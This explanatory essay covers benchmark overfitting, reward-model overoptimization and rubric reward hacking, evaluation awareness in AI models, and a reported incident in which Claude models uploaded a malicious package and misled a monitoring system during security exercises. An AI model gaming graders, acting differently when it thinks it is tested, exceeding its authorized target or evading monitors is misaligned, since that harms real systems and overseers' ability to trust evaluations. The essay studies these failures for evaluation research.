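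Honest people can do the same thing by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who looks for patterns in pure noise. The analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. She kept only the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 that best predicted the training labels into a single prediction rule.

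This rule scored more than 63% accuracy on the held-out set, even though no rule's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Checking a pattern against held-out data is normally good practice, but the analyst mistakenly used the same held-out data both to choose the attributes and to score the result.

### Leaderboards that reveal less

Dwork and colleagues propose putting a program between the analyst and the held-out set. For each model the analyst wants to check, the program does the following:

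1. It measures the model's accuracy on the training data and on the held-out set.
2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, which it varies slightly at random, it reports the training accuracy.
3. Otherwise, it reports the held-out accuracy with a little random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

An analyst whose models don't overfit learns only that the two figures roughly agree. In the noise experiment, the program used a threshold of four points and reported an accuracy close to the true 50%.

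Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size. But their proof requires about seven million held-out examples to guarantee 1,000 answers to within five points with 95% confidence, even if the analyst is allowed to overfit only once. The experiment worked with far less data.

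Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and suits a public contest, where the organizer sees only the submitted answers. The organizer chooses a margin *η*. Let *r*ₜ be the error rate of submission *t* on the hidden answers and *R*ₜ the error rate shown to the team. Then

*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ, rounded to a multiple of *η*, if *r*ₜ < *R*ₜ₋₁ − *η*;
*R*ₜ = *R*ₜ₋₁ otherwise.

So the team sees a new score only when that score beats the team's previous best by more than the margin. The table shows an example with accuracy scores and a margin of one point.

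| Submission | Real score on the hidden answers | Score shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.2% | 70% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 70% |
| 3 | 69.1% | 70% |
| 4 | 71.4% | 71% |
| 5 | 71.9% | 71% |
| 6 | 72.3% | 72% |

The team can't tell that its second submission was better than its third, which is exactly the information the majority-vote attack needs.

The guarantee covers any strategy a team might use. After *k* submissions to a test with *n* hidden answers, the score shown will, with high probability, differ from the true performance of the team's best submission by at most a constant times

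(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3).

On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack can produce an error proportional to √(*k*/*n*), which grows much faster with *k*. The Ladder works because, with a margin of one point, the score shown can improve at most about 100 times, no matter how many submissions the team makes. From most submissions, the team therefore learns only that it didn't set a new record. Blum and Hardt also show that no method can get the error below the order of √(log *k* / *n*).

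This proof is also conservative, requiring about 350,000 hidden answers to guarantee an error below five points after 1,000 submissions. But in the experiment with 4,000 hidden answers, the attack inflated the Ladder's scores only slightly. That experiment used a version that sets its margin automatically, requiring an improvement of more than one standard error of the difference between two submissions.

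The same version hardly affected honest contestants. Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and no team in the top ten moved by more than two places.

The Ladder has two known weaknesses. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that a team can still overfit severely when the hidden test is small. The other weakness is that someone with several accounts gets a separate Ladder for each one. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of hidden data has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the error the same. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so that extra accounts don't help.

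### Why years of reuse did little harm

By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning image-recognition models on the same two tests, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet test and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 test.

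Although this looks like damage from reuse, the later models lost slightly less than the earlier ones. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test, the later models should have lost the most, because they had gone through the most tuning. The ranking hardly changed, and the best ImageNet model's lead over AlexNet, a famous early model, grew from 26.4 points on the old test to 28.2 on the new one.

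Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, the models' scores were almost identical to those on the original test.

Kaggle provides a cleaner comparison because it usually splits its hidden answers at random, using one part for the public leaderboard during the contest and the other to pick the winners. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the scores on the two parts in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little or no sign of overfitting. Even among the top entries, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

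Most of the exceptions had very small tests or splits that weren't random. One contest used only 400 public and 100 private examples. In another, on brain recordings, the organizers split the data by person. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that public and private scores are still generally correlated, though with considerable variation.

Three things probably explain this. ImageNet's standard test has 50,000 images, so the best of 1,000 equally good models would score only about 0.6 percentage points too high. Blum and Hardt suggest that people also behave as if they were using a Ladder, ignoring small changes and keeping a new method only if it is clearly better than the old one. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image-recognition models make very similar predictions, so testing a thousand of them gives far fewer independent chances of a lucky score than testing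 a thousand unrelated models.

Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting reuse makes results more reliable. Their evidence comes from Kaggle, which already limits how often teams can submit, so it can't settle the question. Kaggle contestants also have a good reason not to overfit, since the public score doesn't determine who wins the prize. An AI company that advertises its benchmark score lacks that reason, because the reused score is the one it wants to raise.

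### How training finds a grader's mistakes

People rarely submit thousands of random guesses, but a training process tries thousands of answers and learns from every score. To train a chatbot, a company often collects people's choices between pairs of answers and uses them to train a *reward model* to predict which answers people will prefer. The company then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. Nobody has written down the reward model's criteria, and the chatbot can't inspect the model.

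Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training continues for a long time. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so a large reward model supplied the "true" score instead. The researchers trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimized a language model against these imitations.

They tracked *d*, a measure of how far the language model's answers had moved from those of the starting model. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) In the simplest method, the language model writes *n* answers and the imitation picks the best. The true score then follows

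*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

and under reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, it follows

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*).

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. In both cases the true score rises to a peak and then falls, while the imitation's score keeps rising.

For example, if *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25 in the first formula, picking the best of 10 answers improves the true score by 0.83. The improvement peaks at 1.00 with 148 answers and shrinks to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues fitted their formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

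This fall in the true score means that the search has reached answers the imitation systematically overrates. If the imitation's errors were only random noise that followed a bell curve, choosing a higher-scoring answer would still improve the true score on average, though by less than the gain in the imitation's score.

Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. Penalizing the language model for moving away from its starting point had about the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean formula for the effect of more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a model can safely move from its starting point for a given amount of preference data.

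### Rubrics the model never sees

Many companies now train models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. An AI grader checks each criterion, and the reward is the share it marks as met, weighted by importance.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and scientific questions without showing it the rubrics. They used either a weak grader or a strong one, and kept a panel of three better AI judges out of the training. At regular intervals, they counted how many of the criteria that the grader had just started marking as satisfied the whole panel rejected.

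| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak grader often gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, or accepted a claim the answer had only implied. The trained model got more and more of its new credit from mistakes like these. The strong grader made them about a seventh as often.

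Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how much of the rubric the model had learned. They had the model write answers with the rubric, then calculated how likely it was to write the same answers without it. The two ways of answering became more alike as the panel's scores improved, with a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97. This suggests that the model had learned much of the rubrics' content from the scores alone. With the weak grader, this progress stopped partway through training, while the grader's own scores kept rising.

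A strong grader didn't solve the whole problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. After training with the strong grader on medical questions, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to rewarding answers for including something, and less than 9% went to penalizing errors or unwanted material. The model learned to write longer answers that were more complete but less accurate.

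All the judges in this study were AI models, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each kind of training only once. But the disagreement between the judges was very large, and it appeared to some degree in all four of the main training runs.

If hiding the rubric doesn't help, the trainer could try making it unpredictable. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. This directly tests random weights on a training process, which should respond mainly to the average weights. They show that dropping criteria leaves the average direction of training essentially unchanged but adds noise, mostly to the rewards of answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion.

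The noise from missing criteria slowed the model slightly in learning to exploit the grader, but didn't stop it. In the run on scientific questions with the largest model, the score from a stronger judge not used in training fell 21.5 points from its peak when the rubric was fixed, 18.0 points when 30% of the criteria were missing, and 16.4 points when half were missing.

Judges not used in training can at least show when a model is gaming its training grader. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the outside judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. A developer who saw only the training grader's score would have trained for too long.

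Programmers can use hidden tests in the same way. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents 30 tasks, each with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combine the same features. An agent that has built a working program should pass both. The gap between the two pass rates grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size.

An outside check is necessary because some mistakes do not lower the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a small task in which a model must produce 12 digits but the grader checks only the last two. A correct answer and a wrong one with the right ending get the same reward, so the reward does not steer training toward the correct one.

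### How many uses a secret has

Dwork and colleagues' work also gives a way to calculate how much an evaluator can safely reveal. On a test with 1,000 questions, the chance that a model chosen in advance scores more than five percentage points too high is at most e^(−5), or 0.7%. This limit doubles with each bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question) that the developer first receives about the test. To keep the limit below 5%, the evaluator can reveal only two bits.

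With 10,000 questions, the evaluator can reveal 67 bits, enough for 67 pass-or-fail results or five scores exact to the nearest question. This limit assumes the worst possible use of the information, and the ImageNet and Kaggle results show that ordinary researchers can usually far exceed it without much harm. An evaluator who can't assume that people will use the scores in ordinary ways should return fewer and rougher scores, and keep a separate set of questions for the final result.

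Training uses far more scores than any such budget allows. Yang and colleagues' runs lasted 600 steps, with 16 graded answers per question, or at least 9,600 grades. New questions at every step prevent the model from memorizing answers, but they don't hide the grader's mistakes, because the grader repeats them on new questions.

The outside judge in those runs gave only 30 scores, one every 20 steps. A developer can use these to decide when to stop, though luck will slightly inflate the best of the 30. If the developer instead makes that judge the grader for the next training run, the model will start learning to exploit the judge's mistakes too. Even if the judge's criteria are still secret, training on its scores fits the model to them, so the developer needs a different judge to check the result.

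## When an AI model recognizes that it is being tested

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognized emissions tests. These tests took place in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and the driver following a published schedule of speeds. The fixed schedule let regulators compare cars fairly, but it was very different from ordinary driving. The software detected a test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and then turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

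Researchers at West Virginia University had come across the problem a year earlier by fitting cars with portable measuring equipment and driving them on public roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. From 2017 the European Union required on-road as well as laboratory tests for new models. The rules are public, but traffic, weather, hills and driving style vary from trip to trip, so software has no fixed pattern to detect.

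The test conditions have to vary widely enough, though. A later Volkswagen software update kept one emission control at full strength only between 15 and 33°C, a range that includes the laboratory's temperature but little of the European winter. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that software like this is generally illegal.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to recognize tests during training without anyone intending it. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is probably being tested. Random inspections deter people because they can't tell when one will happen. A model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use doesn't face that uncertainty and could behave well only during tests.

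### Asking, reading and probing

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask the model. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use. For each record, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the task met a practical need or measured performance. Its score for that record was the share of its answers that pointed to a test.

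When Claude Opus 4.6 scores how likely a randomly picked test and a randomly picked real conversation are to be tests, it gives the actual test the higher score 89% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure is 76% for the weakest models and would be 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

These figures depend on the choice of conversations and questions. Every model rated real conversations written by Claude as more natural than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so a collection with more Claude conversations makes tests look easier to spot. Questions that work well for one model can also understate another's ability by up to eight percentage points. Asking a model whether it is being tested can't show whether it would have considered this without being asked. The question may also suggest the answer,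 and the model may not answer honestly.

Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, and count how often it mentions a test. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracks the broader category of *metagaming*, or reasoning about grading or monitoring outside the scenario the model was given. This method reveals thoughts that nobody prompted, but the wording can mislead. One OpenAI model gradually began using "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to graders, and the researchers noticed only after a lot of manual reading. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, Claude Mythos Preview commented on being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mostly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them.

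A model may also act on a thought it doesn't write down. Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026), in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints (labels for kinds of data) to their code more often in tests than in real use. They then replaced parts of the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of testing remained. The difference in type hints between tests and real use was still 7.0% in one model and 65.3% in another.

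Researchers look for unstated awareness in the numbers inside the network. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) used 280 prompts to compare a model's internal activity on answers about testing with its activity on answers about deployment. They used the average difference to make a *probe*, a formula that scores how test-like the activity is. On 120 other prompts, the probe ranked testing above deployment 81% of the time.

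Chaudhary and colleagues also used probes in a 2025 scaling study, which Li and colleagues cite. The study covered four families of open models and found that the internal signal grows predictably with model size. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reported signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the turns in its behavioral audits. In most of these turns, the model had not mentioned a test.

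A probe may respond to something that merely accompanies tests, such as exam-like formatting, and it will miss awareness that the network represents in a more complicated way. Using one also requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give outsiders. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for dangerous behavior, argues that without this access, outside evaluators may soon be unable to make or check strong safety claims.

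### Whether recognition changes behavior

A model that recognizes a test may behave better in order to pass it. It may also behave worse, for example by complying more readily with harmful requests, because there seem to be no real consequences. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* by Abdelnabi and Salem describes both possibilities. A safety test can therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it would be in real use.

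Most of the evidence concerns models that look safer in tests. Bharadwaj summarizes work by the research company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open models more often mention being tested and that this inflates their measured safety. Anthropic tried suppressing the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. It reported modest increases in some kinds of misbehavior, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and limited effects elsewhere, according to the system card passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic also pointed out that wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case the model would also wonder about being tested in real use.

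Feng and colleagues found a further problem with experiments like this. They looked for neurons, the small units of a network, whose activity changed when the open model QwQ-32B mentioned a test in its reasoning. Holding 5,000 of these at their usual level almost stopped the model from mentioning tests. Holding 30,000 also made it refuse fewer harmful requests, even in cases where it hadn't originally mentioned a test. In those cases, its refusal rate fell from 56.5% to 46.4%, but only to 54.5% when they did the same to randomly chosen neurons.

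They divided the overall drop in refusals into three parts:

- The missing mentions of tests explained 4–10%, and this part might really be zero.
- The same neurons also push the model directly toward refusing, which explained 48–57%.
- Unstated awareness and any other internal changes accounted for the remaining 39–47%.

An experiment that seems to make a model less aware of tests may partly be making it less cautious instead. Feng and colleagues measured this effect in only one model, but their result weakens the case that awareness causes most of the good behavior. It doesn't rule that out, since unstated awareness could still explain up to 47% of the drop.

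OpenAI's study of metagaming also found no simple link between metagaming and misbehavior. During part of the training of its o3 model, metagaming became more common in many tests of misbehavior, while the misbehavior stayed frequent or increased. A model can notice a grader without knowing what the grader rewards, and some models guess wrong.

The same uncertainty affects newer results. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. But in about half of its runs, Astra's reasoning discussed how it would be graded. Astra also stayed within its target in the other half, so the awareness it stated can't explain the whole result, though it may have recognized the test in those runs without saying so.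 A correction to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### How training increases recognition

A model trained on tests may learn what tests look like as well as how to behave. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that mentions of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. The scenarios in that test closely resembled ones Anthropic had used in training. The evaluation organization METR found a related problem in Claude Opus 4.6, which passed a published test with its original prompts but sometimes failed reworded versions. This resembles contamination, but the model had learned good behavior for particular prompts rather than test answers.

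Training on tests can't be the whole explanation, because recognition also rises without it. OpenAI trained o3 to be more capable before giving it any safety training, and none of the tasks in this stage were alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. During this stage, the share of o3's responses to alignment tests that mentioned being in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern in the open model OLMo 3. It mentioned tests at about the same rate after two early stages of training, but much more often after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

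A likely reason is that working out how it will be graded helps a model earn rewards on many kinds of task. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model learned that a high score would block its release. During training, its reasoning about being evaluated increased in this version of the test but not in one where a low score would block release. The increase therefore seems to depend on whether the model can gain from thinking about the test.

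This makes it hard to tell how much of the rise in Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from training on similar scenarios. Measuring that would require two copies of a model with the same amount of training, only one of which had been trained on such scenarios.

Further training can make the signs disappear for unclear reasons. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, o3's rate of metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of this phase and release, and its rate of misbehavior from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about graders or only stopped writing about them. Training directly against such reasoning would be risky because training exploits a grader's mistakes, so the model might just learn to avoid detection.

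### Tests built from real usage

The nearest equivalent to driving a car on public roads is to test a new model on things people have really asked. OpenAI's method, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model and remove identifying information.
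2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Count how often it misbehaves, and use this rate as a forecast for real use.
5. After release, compare the forecast with what happened.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from people who had allowed this use of their data. To measure evaluation awareness, they had GPT-5.2 examine its own responses from tests and from real use.

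| Sign of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 | Traditional tests | Real use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model calls the conversation a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Its reasoning discusses grading or oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Its reasoning mentions an alignment test (alignment tests only) | 1.20–26.8% | 0.018% |

For the simulated conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use.

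Real conversations far outnumber tests, so most of the conversations that GPT-5.2 classifies as tests will be real. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, only about 2% of the conversations it flagged would be tests. These false positives give evaluators little protection, because a model that behaved well whenever it classified a conversation as a test would pass nearly every traditional test and could still misbehave in about 95% of real conversations.

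The forecasts were also more useful than OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts that earlier models handled badly. When the real rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, against 54% for the older method, in cases where the two could be compared. But for GPT-5.4 the simulations were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. The largest error was in predicting how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulations predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments.

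These differences matter most for agents, which edit files and send requests to other computers. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to detect. OpenAI therefore had another AI model imitate the other computers' replies. At first, a judge comparing real and simulated work mistook the simulation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the imitating model was given access to the original conversation, the code and examples of past replies, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

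Outsiders usually can't get a company's private conversations, but they can use public ones for a rough independent check. When Williams and colleagues made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

However, simulations based on ordinary conversations can miss rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Old conversations also can't include situations that only a new model's abilities will create. Developers still need to invent scenarios for these cases, and invented scenarios are the easiest for a model to recognize.

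### More realistic scenarios and unpublished descriptions

Adding realistic detail to an invented scenario doesn't always keep a model from recognizing a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that open models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. A simulated office full of convincing emails may still look like a test if nobody would really give an AI model that job.

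Telling a model that it isn't being tested can make it much less likely to treat a prompt as a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model whose output contained a special marker when it treated a prompt as a test. A sentence saying that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. A sentence saying that the model was deployed worked less well, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested. But if developers routinely say such things falsely, later models may learn to distrust them even when they are true.

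Developers can also keep descriptions of tests out of training data, so that a model can't learn from them how the tests work. Feng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues, which found that models that know how evaluations are designed score as safer. This supports filtering the data but doesn't show how much it would help. The results for GPT-5.2 suggest that filtering wouldn't be enough, because it can hide the details of a particular test but not what tests generally look like. The model recognized OpenAI's private tests about as reliably as public ones, mostly from obvious features such as exam-style questions.

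The IAPS policy paper *Evaluation Awareness* recommends better testing and stronger safeguards after release. The safeguards would still work if a model had passed its tests only because it recognized that it was being tested.

### When a model takes reality for a test

The opposite mistake can do much more damage. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models entered real organizations' systems during security exercises. Each model had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a fictional target. Each was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercise, and the models could reach the internet.

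Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it mostly described the internet in its reasoning as an elaborate simulation. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized its target as a real company but wrongly assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise.

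In July, Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed the attacks mostly to operational failures and to the models' belief that everything was simulated. In September, Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the results of its actions one at a time, judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet.

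Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When it added stronger signs that the target was real just before the model committed to uploading the package, the model said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went beyond the exercise about 45% of the time, as before. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Reminding the model which systems it could attack made it stop 90% of the time if the reminder came last, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns after it.

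Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems into classifying the environment as simulated, so the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half.

Anthropic found no single cause, but suggests that training mostly in simulations may have made its models too ready to assume they are in one. Suppose that 99 of every 100 environments a model has encountered were simulated. If simulations never contain a working payment page, finding one is strong evidence that the environment is real. If realistic simulations contain them as often as the real internet does, the model should still assume a 99% chance that it is in a simulation after finding one. More realistic tests therefore also make it harder for a model to recognize a real environment. This doesn't excuse Mythos 5, because its own copies could correctly interpret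 the evidence it had.

It is also hard to test whether newer models would repeat the mistake. In 150 simulated replays, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. A simulation can show that a model behaves recklessly when it thinks nothing is real, but not how often it would wrongly think so on the real internet. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty these incidents created.

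A safer aim is to make the model respect the same limits whether or not it thinks the situation is real. Anthropic developed training tasks that could not be completed legitimately, in which a model was rewarded for stopping. It left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now calls that a mistake. On a 1-to-10 scale where lower is better, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

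## What is lost when judgment is turned into explicit measures

Hidden test questions, scoring formulas and visit dates are usually written down somewhere, but some evaluators rely on unwritten criteria. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, gives the example of a pediatrician who can tell at a glance that a baby needs immediate attention. She draws on the baby's skin tone, movement, eye contact and other signs, but she couldn't give a hospital manager a rule to apply in her place. This is *tacit judgment*, skilled assessment that the assessor cannot fully put into rules.

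If the hospital replaced her glance with a checklist, anyone could apply the checklist and see whether staff had followed it. Several writers argue that institutions lose something valuable when they replace judgment this way. Others argue that institutions adopted written rules because outsiders had good reasons not to trust the experts.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His main example was that people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. The police can help a witness describe a face by showing pictures of noses and mouths to choose from, but the witness still can't explain how they match the pictures to their memory.

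In an earlier book Polanyi used the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers toward that side, and the resulting curve keeps the bicycle up. The radius of the curve must be about

*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan *θ*),

where *v* is the speed, *θ* the angle of lean and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At a lean of 5 degrees, that is 29 meters at a speed of 5 meters per second and 117 meters at twice the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and learning it doesn't stop a beginner from falling off.

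A skill that nobody can put into words may still be easy to evaluate, as anyone can see whether a cyclist stays up. Polanyi's point therefore supports unwritten criteria only where judging the result also takes skill. Nguyen calls a result that outsiders can recognize a "litmus test". Bridge-builders have one, because their bridges either stand or fall, but he thinks art and morality have none. In rock climbing, outsiders can see whether a climber reaches the top, but they are bad at telling which climbs are hard, so they have to trust climbers' own difficulty ratings.

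### A forest made for counting

The political scientist James C. Scott gave this subject much of its vocabulary in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He uses "legibility" to describe people and land that have been arranged so that officials can count and control them from a distance, for example through fixed surnames and land registers. His use of the term applies to the things being assessed, whereas a legible criterion is one that outsiders can apply. His first example is German scientific forestry, which began in the 18th century.

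1. Officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much income a forest could yield each year from timber. They ignored the leaves that villagers fed to their animals, the bark, the fruit and the grazing.
2. To estimate the timber, assistants walked side by side through a sample plot, carrying nails in five colors for five sizes of tree. They hammered a matching nail into every tree, then counted the nails they had left.
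3. Foresters worked out how much wood a standard tree contained at each size and age, and put the figures into tables.
4. They then replanted forests to fit the tables. They cleared the undergrowth and planted a single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows of the same age.
5. The first crop grew very well, partly because the old mixed forest had enriched the soil.
6. Later crops grew worse. An estimate that Scott quotes puts the loss of production at 20 to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce. Foresters ended up putting out nesting boxes and ant colonies to replace some of what they had removed.

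The well-known decline in timber may not have made the policy a mistake by the officials' own standard. A spruce crop takes about 80 years to mature. If the second harvest is 25% smaller and the owner discounts the future at 4% a year, the loss is worth only about 1% of the first harvest. An owner who foresaw this might still have planted spruce. But the villagers' loss began as soon as the undergrowth was gone, and it never appeared in the tables.

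The foresters sincerely pursued the number they had chosen, and nobody gamed it, so keeping the tables secret would have made no difference. Secrecy can stop people from exploiting a measure's omissions, but it doesn't correct them.

Scott contrasts this kind of knowledge with *metis*, a Greek word he uses for practical skill that people acquire by adapting to particular conditions. A harbor pilot, for example, knows the currents and sandbanks of one port. Scott argues that formal systems depend on such skill, though it goes unacknowledged. When Paris taxi drivers wanted to protest, they sometimes followed every traffic regulation exactly, which brought traffic to a halt.

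Besides counting, James Scott's worst cases, such as Soviet collectivization, needed rulers who had great confidence in their plans and the power to impose them, and a population too weak to resist. He doesn't conclude that states should stop counting, and Understanding Society's *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) reads him as opposed to authoritarianism, not science.

### What law schools did with the formula

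Law schools could read the formula behind the *U.S. News* rankings and respond to it. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder spent years interviewing deans, admissions staff and others about the rankings. Schools cut the number of full-time students, created make-work jobs and found many smaller ways to raise their position.

| What the magazine counted | What some schools did |
| --- | --- |
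| Test scores of new full-time students | Moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high scores, and took lower scorers as transfers in the second year, when their scores no longer counted |
| The share of applicants rejected | Encouraged applications from people with little chance of getting in |
| Reputation among other law schools | Sent expensive brochures to the people who filled in the survey |
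| Students per teacher in the fall | Asked professors to take their leave in the spring |

Only some of these cases are gaming in the strict sense. A school that pays to attract applicants with high test scores does get students with higher scores, but it then has less money for poorer applicants, a loss the formula did not count.

*U.S. News* has repeatedly changed its ranking rules. In an interview for GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), an article about his and Espeland's book, Sauder said that whenever the magazine tries to improve a measure, "people find ways to game the measures". Even a change that works can do harm. To discourage make-work jobs, the magazine gave less credit for jobs that a school paid for itself, but some schools also paid for fellowships that let graduates work for legal charities. In November 2022 Yale's law school, which the magazine had always ranked first, stopped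 supplying data. Its dean complained that the formula treated graduates on these fellowships almost as if they were unemployed. The magazine then gave such fellowships full credit, which again gives schools a reason to pay for their graduates' jobs.

Someone who knew the schools could probably tell a serious fellowship from a fake job, but a rule based only on who pays the salary can't separate them. Hiding the weights would have made the fake jobs a riskier investment, but it would not have helped the magazine distinguish them from serious fellowships.

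Espeland and Sauder also found that the rankings changed what administrators wanted. At first, according to Nguyen's summary, many weighed the financial importance of the rankings against their other values. Within a decade, most seem to have adopted the rankings as their main goal.

### Reasons an outsider can follow

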